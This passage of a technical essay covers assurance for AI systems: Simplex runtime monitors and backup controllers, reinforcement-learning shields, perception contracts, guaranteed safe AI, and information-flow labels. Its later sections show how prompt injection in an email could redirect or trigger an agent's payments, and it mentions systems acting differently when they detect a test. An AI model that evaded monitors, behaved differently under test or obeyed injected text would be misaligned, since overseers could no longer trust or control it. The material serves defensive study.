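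This result does not by itself rule out a checker for agents. No algorithm can decide exactly which programs are memory-safe either, so Rust's compiler rejects some harmless ones, and a checker for agents could do the same. But its developers would need a definition of harm to know which programs to reject, and they don't have one. They can only choose narrower properties, such as the other three in the table, and accept that an agent can satisfy them all and still do damage.

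### Accidents in which no part failed

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection to treating safety as a property of a component. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she distinguishes reliability, the probability that something meets its specification over time, from safety, the absence of accidents. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but its safety depends on what flows through it and what happens elsewhere in the plant when it closes. Calling the valve "safe" without that context is therefore meaningless.

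Her main example is the crash of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. When it unfolded its landing legs during descent, the movement produced brief false signals in the leg sensors, which was normal and expected. The software's designers had been told that a leg signal meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications. More reliable parts would not have helped, because the mistake was in how the parts worked together.

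Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that benchmark scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment are properties of a component, and that they are necessary for responsible design but not enough to show that a system is safe. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They compare this with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the airliner. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

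The problem also has a simple mathematical form. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents an AI system as a set of abilities and rules for combining them. Let $u_1$ be reading customer records, $u_2$ sending email to outsiders and $f$ leaking the records, which requires both. If $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ is everything a system with the abilities $A$ can do, then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}.$$

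Two agents that each have one of the two abilities can leak the records together, though neither can alone. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks using several tools had steps that needed two or more abilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often combining abilities is dangerous.

### The reply from contract-based design

Unlike the guarantee in Spera's example, RustBelt's still holds when engineers combine components, because each library has to be safe with every possible caller. Spera's agents passed a weaker test, in which each only had to be safe on its own. An agent that gives customer records to any partner that asks would fail a test covering every possible partner.

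In contract-based design, engineers write down what each component assumes about the others. Rushby describes the standard method, called assume/guarantee reasoning. Suppose component $A$ guarantees $p$ as long as its surroundings provide $q$, and component $B$ guarantees $q$ as long as its surroundings provide $p$. Under certain technical conditions, engineers can conclude that the two together guarantee both:

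$$\frac{A \text{ guarantees } p \text{ assuming } q \qquad B \text{ guarantees } q \text{ assuming } p}{A \text{ and } B \text{ together guarantee } p \text{ and } q}$$

Without the conditions, the argument is circular. One condition that avoids the circularity is that each component relies only on what the other has already done.

Comparing an accurate contract for the Mars Polar Lander's legs with one for its software could have caught the mistake. The software assumed that a leg signal always meant touchdown, and the legs did not guarantee that. However, someone would first have had to think of describing the signals the legs produced in flight.

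Tools can help find such missing assumptions. Rushby analysed a safety device in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker accepts the result only if they agree. An automated search found a case in which both processors work correctly and the device still gives a wrong answer. A faulty distributor sends them two different wrong inputs, which happen to produce the same output. Comparing the inputs as well fixes this.

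Contracts cover only the interactions that engineers have anticipated. In Rushby (2001), *Modular Certification*, the example is Concorde's tyres. Their normal interface with the aircraft concerns things like weight, grip and heat. But a disintegrating tyre can pierce a fuel tank in the wing, and no contract about weight and grip would mention that. Rushby concedes that certifying components separately is therefore infeasible in general, and proposes a narrower version for software functions that share an aircraft's computers. It has three requirements:

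- The shared computer keeps the functions apart, so that a faulty one can affect others only through the data it supplies or by doing its own job badly. Engineers call this partitioning.
- Each contract also covers what a component does after it, or something it depends on, has failed.
- A failure in one component must not cause a worse failure in another.

Leveson's own work includes a case where controlled interfaces succeeded. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control to its division into separate sectors and flight phases, with strict limits on how controllers hand over aircraft between them. The division works because its designers planned it with the whole system and its dangers in mind.

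As Leveson argues, engineers have to study the whole system to learn which properties matter and how components can affect each other. Once they have chosen a precise property and blocked the other ways components can affect each other, they can check components separately, as in contract-based design. Doshi and colleagues combine the two approaches for AI agents. They use Leveson's method of hazard analysis, which starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to the behaviour that could cause them. For the calendar agent, the loss is the user's privacy, so the rule is that no email may contain details that should be kept private from its recipient. A program outside the agent would check each tool call against this rule.

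Doshi and colleagues tested this on a formal model of the agent rather than a working agent. An automated search soon found a sequence of steps that leaked private data without the rules, but found none with the rules in place among all sequences up to a fixed length. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. The result depends on correct labels for what is private. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with a narrow task because precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose agent.

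Rushby's treatment of failed components also suggests an approach for learned modules that nobody can write a contract for. In the worst case, engineers can try to show that a component stays safe with no assumptions about its neighbour, even if the neighbour behaves as if it were malicious. For example, an aircraft's thrust reverser may normally use data from the engine controller, but it checks the data and does something safe if the data is corrupt or stops arriving. A component that receives a language model's output can do the same if it has a safe action to fall back on and the model can't affect it in any other way.

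## What can confine a learned module that nobody can prove correct?

About 4% of Android's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, and an expert can read those blocks and argue that they are correct. In a self-driving car, the unverified part is often most of the system. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving system called TransFuser++, which uses neural networks to turn camera images and laser readings into a planned path, and then into steering, throttle and brake commands. The learned part does almost all the driving, and the code that people can check is a thin layer around it.

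Nobody can vouch for a learned module the way an expert can vouch for an unsafe block, so the guarantee must either hold for every output the module could produce or rest on a measured error rate.

Measured failure rates are weaker evidence than they sound. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. At 95% confidence, this record only shows that the rate is below about three per million miles, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of finishing the test without a failure. The record also applies only to the test conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

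### A checked backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, can give a guarantee that holds for every output. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- a high-performance controller, here a neural network, which normally runs the system and which nobody trusts;
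- a safe controller, which is simpler and can stop the system or hold it steady;
- a runtime monitor, which decides from moment to moment which controller is in charge.

The safe controller does not have to be good at the task. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

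The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. Nesti and colleagues tested this on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that software balances upright by swinging the arm it is hinged to. Control engineers can analyse such a system with a Lyapunov function $V$, a quantity rather like energy that is zero when the rod is upright and still, and keeps falling while the safe controller is running. If $V$ behaves this way in every state where it is below some limit $c$, the safe controller can recover from all of those states, so the monitor has to switch before the network raises $V$ past $c$.

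The other test used a small rover. It is hard to write equations that cover every danger a rover may meet, so the monitor instead enforced a safety envelope, which can limit variables such as speed and distance from obstacles. In both tests the backup handled the network's unsafe behaviour.

None of this works if the learned module can interfere with the monitor, the way a Rust unsafe block can interfere with checked code that shares its memory. Nesti and colleagues avoid this by running the network in one virtual machine and the monitor, backup controller, sensing and motor control in another. A small program called a hypervisor keeps the two apart on the same chip. The monitor can also switch to the backup controller when the network's answer arrives late, because neural-network software often has unpredictable delays.

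### A monitor for a car

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. A learned driver chooses the acceleration, and a monitor checks the situation every $T = 0.1$ seconds. The car can accelerate at up to $a = 3$ m/s² and brake at $b = 5$ m/s². In one cycle, a car with speed $v$ travels at most $vT + \tfrac12 aT^2$ and ends with a speed of at most $v + aT$. The monitor should therefore brake when the gap is no larger than

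$$D(v) = vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 m/s, the car may travel 2.0 m during the cycle and speed up to 20.3 m/s. It would then need 41.2 m to stop, so the monitor must act when the gap falls to 43.2 m.

To see why this is enough, suppose that at the start of a cycle the car can stop in time by braking at once. If the gap is larger than $D(v)$, the monitor lets the learned driver act, and the car can still stop in time even after a cycle of full acceleration. If the gap is $D(v)$ or less, the monitor brakes, and the car stops in time. So if the car can stop in time at the start of the first cycle, it never hits the obstacle.

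The argument doesn't depend on how the learned driver works. The driver could be a neural network of any size, a random number generator or an attacker. Protecting against every possible output requires only 3.2 m beyond the 40 m needed to brake from 20 m/s.

The argument depends on the road and the car. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 m/s², stopping from 20.3 m/s takes 51.5 m, and the car may crash even though the monitor follows its rule. The argument also assumes that the obstacle stays still and that the speed and gap readings are right.

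Stopping can also be a poor response. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier system, Perception Simplex, that could override the learned driver only by stopping the car completely. It treated everything in view as if it were in the car's path, so it might brake for something in the next lane.

### When the backup is learned too

For some systems, nobody can prove in advance that the backup controller is safe either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. Before the system carries out a command from the main controller, the backup controller works out a sequence of commands that would lead to safety afterwards. A checker tests the whole sequence against a model of the system. If the sequence passes, the system carries out the main controller's command and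 keeps the sequence in reserve. If it fails, the system follows the last sequence that passed.

The backup can then be a neural network that sometimes makes mistakes, because the system uses only plans that the checker has tested. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. The trusted base is the checker and the model of how the aircraft move.

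*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to controllers built on foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind language models. The learned controller proposes actions, but its authority over the machine depends on the monitor. This works because engineers can specify which states of the machine are unsafe, such as being too close to an obstacle. A contract summary has no comparable measurement for a monitor to check.

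### Shields that remove unsafe actions

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by trial and error, with numerical rewards for good results. The agent has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad, which is a problem if an action can damage a robot, for example. A shield prevents such damage by removing dangerous actions before the agent chooses.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the steps on small grid worlds, one of which has a slippery floor next to lava:

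1. Build a model of the grid, with the probability of each result of each action.
2. State the safety property, for example that the agent never enters the lava.
3. Compute the risk of violating it for every combination of state and action.
4. At every step, let the agent choose only among actions whose risk is below a threshold.

With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent stayed away from the lava, earned high rewards early in training and committed only a few violations. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second environment, the shield assumed that everything outside the agent's control would behave as badly as possible, and allowed no risk.

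A low risk threshold for each action can still allow a high total risk over many actions. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

A shield does not depend on how the agent learns, so engineers can put the same one around any learning algorithm, but they need a model to build it. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes how to build a shield from data when the model is not known in advance. The method uses some of the data to propose a larger safe region and separate data to test it, and the shield grows only if the proposal passes.

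The number of possible states is a harder problem. A 10-by-10 grid has 100 positions, so five objects moving around it have $100^5$, or 10 billion, combinations of positions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the problem into smaller models and computes their shields in parallel, but still concludes that shielding needs to scale better.

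### When the learned module supplies the facts

The braking monitor relies on a measurement of the gap to the obstacle. Suppose a second neural network estimates the gap from camera images and overstates it by 10 m. When the monitor reads 43.2 m and brakes, the obstacle is really 33.2 m away. The car needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s (30 km/h), even though the monitor has no bug and the proof has no mistake.

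Checked code can confine a module if it can test the module's outputs, but not if the test relies on facts the module supplies. This also applies to software that doesn't control physical machinery. For example, a checked rule that blocks confidential documents from leaving a company is no more reliable than the language model that decides which documents are confidential.

One way to confine such a module is to check it against a source that isn't a neural network. *Perception Simplex* (2022) keeps the learned driving system in control but adds a safety layer with its own obstacle detector, which applies ordinary geometry to readings from a LiDAR, a laser range sensor. If the learned system misses an obstacle and a collision is likely, the safety layer abandons the trip and stops the car.

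Engineers can work out when this detector is certain to succeed. According to Bansal and colleagues, it always detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge kx + b_0,$$

where $k$ and $b_0$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. To take invented values, let $k$ be 0.01 and $b_0$ be 0.2 m. The detector is then certain to see an obstacle half a metre high only within 30 m. Setting $D(v) = 30$ in the braking formula gives a top speed of 16.5 m/s. A car that has to stop for such obstacles can't safely drive at 20 m/s, however good its learned driver is. The proof also assumes working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

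Bansal and colleagues want to make the safety layer less cautious by letting it use some learned outputs, which safety standards normally prohibit. In their design, the safety layer uses the learned lane detector to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane and only release the throttle for those in the next lane. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection is independent of the learned obstacle detector, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They also prove that the safety layer must not use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because a fault in that shared input could make the detector miss an obstacle and disable its backup at the same time.

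The guarantee covers cases where only the obstacle detector fails. If the lane detector fails too, the safety layer may find an obstacle and then disregard it as being in another lane. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault causes an accident directly, $f_2$ the same for a missed obstacle, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both modules fail, the probability of an accident is

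$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3,$$

compared with $f_1$ if the safety layer ignores lanes. With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, it rises from 10% to about 50%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that depends on how rarely the two modules fail together. In TransFuser++ both outputs come from one end-to-end model working on the same sensor data, so something that confuses one may well confuse the other.

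### Contracts for perception networks

If the system has to rely on a camera, engineers can try to bound its error. If the camera never overstates the gap by more than 10 m, a monitor can brake at a reading of 53.2 m, and the original proof holds again. A perception contract generalizes this bound. Astorga, Hsieh, Madhusudan and Mitra set out the idea in 2023, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) develops it for aircraft that use cameras to land.

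Let $x$ be the true state of the car, $e$ the surroundings, such as light and weather, and $h(x,e)$ the network's estimate. The contract $M$ gives a set of permitted estimates $M(x)$ for each state. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains, it has to meet two conditions, which in simplified notation are:

$$h(x,e) \in M(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in R,\ e \in E,$$

$$x \in R \text{ and } m \in M(x) \ \Rightarrow\ \text{the next state is in } R.$$

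Here $R$ is a set of safe states and $E$ is the range of surroundings the contract covers. The second line requires the car to stay safe whichever permitted estimate it receives. This requirement concerns ordinary control code, and engineers can prove it, as they have for lane-keeping cars and automated landing.

Nobody has a formula for every image a camera might take of an obstacle 33 m away, so researchers build the network's contract from sample images. If 3,000 independent images produce no violation, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. At ten images a second, a rate of 0.1% would still mean a bad estimate about every 100 seconds. Successive video frames are also far from independent, and images from a sunny week show little about fog.

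So a perception contract turns an unconditional guarantee into one that depends on a measured error rate. Some recent work makes that dependence explicit. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) attaches a probability to the guarantee and checks the underlying model in the environment where the system will operate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises some earlier methods for lacking a formal link between actual perception errors and safety. Conformal prediction can help provide that link by using test data to replace a single estimate with a set that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 99%. A shield can then allow only actions that are safe for every possibility in the set.

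### Proving properties of the network itself

A neural network is a long calculation, so in principle a tool can prove things about it directly. Many networks consist of additions, multiplications and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a tiny one with output

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1),$$

where $x$ is between −1 and 3, and suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. A quick method bounds each part separately. The first is between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so $y$ is between −2 and 3, which doesn't settle the question. A slower method splits the problem into cases. If $x$ is negative, $y$ is 0; if $x$ is between 0 and 1, $y$ equals $x$; and if $x$ is larger, $y$ is exactly 1. This proves the claim.

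Each use of the maximum function can double the number of cases, so 30 uses can produce over a billion. Tools keep the number down by combining quick bounds with selective splitting, or they translate the problem into logical formulas or mixed-integer programs, for which good general solvers exist. Eight teams ran such tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in a contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

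Size remains the main limit. Bansal and colleagues consider these methods to require too much computation for the large networks in current self-driving systems. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far larger than the tools can usefully verify. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a proof about exact arithmetic is irrelevant to the network that actually runs, because computers round numbers at every step.

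Engineers can sometimes confine a learned module without proving it correct. To ensure that a learned driver never accelerates at more than 3 m/s², they can add one line of checked code that caps its output, which works for a network of any size. For properties that involve the whole system, they can train a second, smaller network as a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, and verify that instead. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes how to verify the certificate while the system runs. But a tool can prove only properties that have been stated mathematically, and nobody has yet stated "the camera recognises every pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

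### How safety standards mark such parts

Long before neural networks became common, safety engineers had a label for components they could not vouch for. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls them "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers off-the-shelf software not written for medical devices and older software without adequate development records. Manufacturers must list each item with its maker and version, state what the device needs from it, and consider how its failure could harm a patient.

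Like Rust's mark, the SOUP label makes unchecked parts easy to find, but it depends on a component's history. A reliable mathematics library from the internet is SOUP, while a neural network that the manufacturer trained in-house with complete records arguably is not, even though nobody can explain its outputs. A draft of the second edition of IEC 62304, on the website of the British standards body BSI, applies the SOUP rules to embedded software and treats training data as having its own life cycle. It leaves data quality and the validation of emergent AI behaviour out of scope. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2 changes* gives 2027 as the expected publication date, but IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2 medical software changes* reports that it may slip to 2029.

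Standards for functional safety, which concerns equipment that must respond correctly to hazards, deal with AI more directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function around it. The braking monitor is a conventional safety function of this kind, but a camera network that measures the gap for the monitor is part of the safety function. The report also covers the use of AI to develop safety functions.

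A more detailed specification, TS 22440, is in preparation. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, its guidance will again include conventional safety functions around AI. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples, and the comment period for a draft of it closed in April 2026.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to much more powerful AI systems. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. In the car example, the equations of motion are the world model, "never hit the obstacle" is the specification, and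 the argument about $D(v)$ is the proof.

They argue that testing alone can't justify deploying a system that might cause a catastrophe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing is even less reliable when there are attackers or when a system behaves differently because it detects a test. An explicit model also lets outsiders see and challenge the developers' assumptions. Safety is a property of the whole system, as Leveson also argues, and the specification can be written at that level, so engineers can define a collision without having to define correct object recognition.

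The proposal allows for mistakes in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitors that check the model's assumptions during operation, and a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions.

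Critics doubt that the world model can be good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proof covered only bugs in the program, not the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. A proof about the world also needs accurate data on its current state, which can be the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. The camera that overstates the gap is a small example of this difficulty. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the proposal moves the problem from the AI system to the world model without solving it.

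In a comment, Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that Dickson is wrong to say the approach promises zero failures, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof without giving the exact temperature. If observations contradict the model, a monitor can hand control to a backup.

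A commenter on that reply, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls the claim that such models are feasible "risible" and says that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The point about monitoring seems too strong, because the braking proof holds only if the brakes are good, and a monitor can check that by comparing the car's actual deceleration with the expected value. But the monitor can check only what its sensors reveal. If the camera overstates every gap by 10 m, the readings still shrink at the car's speed, so they match the model, and only an independent measurement would expose the error.

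The dispute is partly about which systems the proposal is for. Engineers can bound how a car moves, but a guarantee that a chatbot won't manipulate people would seem to require similar bounds on human psychology, and another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would set them. Ammann says the approach suits some threats and not others.

### What happened to the programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's proposed actions before they took effect. ARIA planned to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

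The plan has changed substantially. ARIA stopped a competition for £18 million of machine-learning research and put the money into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, and now thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications to physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had hoped to show a safer way to deploy high-risk AI than through a general chat service, but rapid progress in AI had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make such AI openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. The revised plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become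 less likely and makes cybersecurity the first application.

By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tried to break the results. The critics' objection is weaker here because a program is already a system of symbols. A proof about it still depends on assumptions about hardware and attackers, though. This task also differs from confining a learned module, because the AI helps write the software and the proof but need not be part of the software that runs. Ammann's plan still lists a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup among possible later applications, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

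## How does information-flow typing follow a model's influence?

A monitor can confine a learned driver because the driver acts only through a few numbers for steering, throttle and brake. A language model's output can reach many more parts of a system. An email summary may go to the user, into a database, into another model's prompt, or into the condition that decides whether a payment happens. Marking the summarising function as unverified does not mark the summary in any of these places.

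Information-flow typing gives each value a label recording whether it is secret and whether it came from an untrusted source. Fixed rules copy the label to everything the value influences, much as Lean adds `sorryAx` to every theorem that depends on an unfinished proof. A compiler can apply the rules before the program runs, or an interpreter can apply them while it runs.

### Labels and their order

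Let S stand for secret and U for untrusted. A label is the set of letters that apply, so there are four:

| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | {}: text in the program itself | {S}: the user's address book |
| **Untrusted** | {U}: a web page | {U, S}: an email from outside |

Information may flow from one label to another if the second has every letter of the first. Text from a web page may therefore go into a {U, S} variable but not into an {S} one. If a program combines two values, the result gets the letters of both, so text from a web page combined with a phone number from the address book is {U, S}.

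An ordered set with a combining operation of this kind is called a lattice. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, argued that the structure follows from what information flow means. For example, a policy that lets a program store $a + b$ in $c$ must also let it copy $a$ to $c$, because $b$ might be 0. The label of a combined value therefore has to be at least as restrictive as the label of each input. Writing $\sqsubseteq$ for "may flow to" and $\sqcup$ for the combination, we get

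$$\ell_1 \sqsubseteq \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2, \qquad \ell_2 \sqsubseteq \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2,$$

and $\ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2$ is the least restrictive label for which both hold. Nothing limits a lattice to two letters. One of Denning's examples has separate letters for medical, financial and criminal records, which gives eight labels.

A single set of rules can protect both secrecy and integrity (the trustworthiness of data). Very secret data may go almost nowhere, while very trusted data may go anywhere, so the rules rank secret above public but untrusted above trusted. Information may only move upwards, which stops secrets from reaching the public and strangers' text from reaching the bank.

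### Influence without copying

Denning distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program copies or calculates with a value, from implicit flows, in which the value affects what the program does. This is an implicit flow:

```
recipient = "Acme"
if summary_mentions_bolt:
    recipient = "Bolt"
```

Both names are trusted text from the program, and no word of the summary ends up in `recipient`. But the summary determines who gets paid. This is true even when the second assignment never runs, because `recipient` stays "Acme" only if the summary doesn't mention Bolt. This makes implicit flows awkward to track at run time, when an interpreter runs only the branch the program takes.

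A compiler can look at both branches. Denning and Denning described how to do this in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), and Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, turned the method into typing rules. The rules for assignment and branching are, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\frac{x : \tau\ \textit{var} \qquad e : \tau}{x := e \;:\; \tau\ \textit{cmd}} \qquad\qquad \frac{e : \tau \qquad c_1 : \tau\ \textit{cmd} \qquad c_2 : \tau\ \textit{cmd}}{\textbf{if } e \textbf{ then } c_1 \textbf{ else } c_2 \;:\; \tau\ \textit{cmd}}$$

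Here $\tau$ is a label. A variable of type $\tau\ \textit{var}$ stores information labelled $\tau$ or lower, and a command of type $\tau\ \textit{cmd}$ assigns only to variables labelled $\tau$ or higher. The compiler may raise the label of an expression, since treating trusted text as untrusted does no harm. It may lower the label of a command, since a command that changes only untrusted variables changes only variables labelled trusted or higher.

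If `recipient` is a trusted variable, assigning "Bolt" to it is a trusted command. The condition comes from the summary and is untrusted, so the branching rule requires an untrusted command inside the branch. The compiler can't relabel the command as untrusted or the condition as trusted, so it rejects the program. If `recipient` were an untrusted variable, the compiler would accept the program, but a payment tool that required a trusted recipient would reject the value.

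### Noninterference

The rules would be of little use if influence could still get around them. Volpano and colleagues proved that it cannot, in the following sense. Write $\mu \sim_n \nu$ if two states of the program's memory agree on every variable whose label may flow to $n$. If the compiler accepts a program $c$, then for every label $n$,

$$\mu \sim_n \nu, \quad c \text{ turns } \mu \text{ into } \mu', \quad c \text{ turns } \nu \text{ into } \nu' \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \mu' \sim_n \nu'.$$

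This is noninterference, the property that was too strict for the calendar agent. When $n$ is "trusted", it means that if you run the program twice with the same trusted inputs but different untrusted ones, and both runs finish, the trusted results are the same. An attacker therefore can't change a trusted value by rewriting the email. When $n$ is "public", the same guarantee holds for public results when only the secret inputs differ.

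Noninterference compares pairs of runs, so nobody can confirm it by watching a single run. It also misses some leaks. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* describes a program that loops forever if a secret number is anything but 0. Anyone who sees it finish learns that the number is 0, but the definition misses this leak because it covers only pairs of runs that both finish. Another of Smith's programs took twice as long on one machine when the secret was 0, because of how the processor cached memory. Most research on information flow leaves out timing.

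Volpano and colleagues named two features that their theorem could not cover. One was a random number generator, which can make two runs from the same starting point give different results. The other was an operation that declares an untrusted value trusted. They thought it would be hard to say what the analysis guaranteed if programmers could use such an operation. AI agents tend to need both features, because language models usually generate words partly at random and many tasks depend on something an outsider wrote.

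### An email, a summary and a payment

Consider an assistant that summarises an emailed invoice and pays it. The comments show each value's label:

```
prefix  = "Summarise this invoice: "     # {}
email   = fetch_email("Acme")            # {U, S}
prompt  = prefix + email                 # {U, S}
summary = ask_model(prompt)              # {U, S}
account = find_account_number(summary)   # {U, S}
send_money(account, 120)                 # stops here
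```

The payment tool accepts a recipient only if its label may flow to {S}, so the account number may be secret but must be trusted. The label {U, S} may not flow to {S}, so the program stops before any money moves. It stops whether or not the email contains an attack, because the tool checks only the label, not whether the text looks suspicious.

If the program takes Acme's account number from the address book instead, the label is {S} and the payment goes through. The email can still appear on the user's screen or in a private note, since neither requires trusted text.

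The program could also use the email only to decide whether to pay:

```
if "payment due" in summary:
    send_money(address_book["Acme"], 120)   # also stops
```

To catch this at run time, an interpreter can keep a label for the program counter, the record of which instruction comes next. Denning credits the idea to Fenton, who used it in an abstract computer. On entering the branch, the interpreter adds the condition's label to the program counter's, and everything the program computes inside the branch gets at least that combined label. The account number's label becomes {U, S}, so the tool rejects it. The email's author could not have redirected this payment but could have triggered it. Some users wouldn't mind that, and strict labelling can block a lot of harmless work of this kind.

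### The label on a model's answer

The interpreter gave `summary` the label of the whole prompt because, under Denning's rule for functions, a function's result gets the combined labels of all its inputs. A language model's input is everything in its context, which may include the developer's instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and tool results.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, at present, we can only assume that a model's output carries the union of its input labels. Checking whether the output repeats anything from an email can miss the email's influence. For example, the email could tell the model to call an invoice urgent if the amount is over £100, and the word "urgent" would not show where it came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests research directions, including labels that estimate how much an output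 reveals about each input, and separate labels for different messages in the context.

A type system for agents need not track influence. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) describes one that treats a model call as a function from text to text. It can show that an agent's parts fit together and that a loop with a fixed limit will end, provided each call ends. But it would give the summary and the program's own text the same type.

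Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that a system called FIDES labels the planning model's context by combining the labels of everything the model has seen. After the model reads one outside email, its context is untrusted, and so is every later action it proposes in that conversation. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the context label can quickly become too restrictive. The usual remedy is to keep the email out of the planner's context.

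### A planner and a reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the design assumes that it may obey an attacker at any moment. Ordinary software called the controller passes things between them. To summarise an email, they would work as follows:

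1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the real text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

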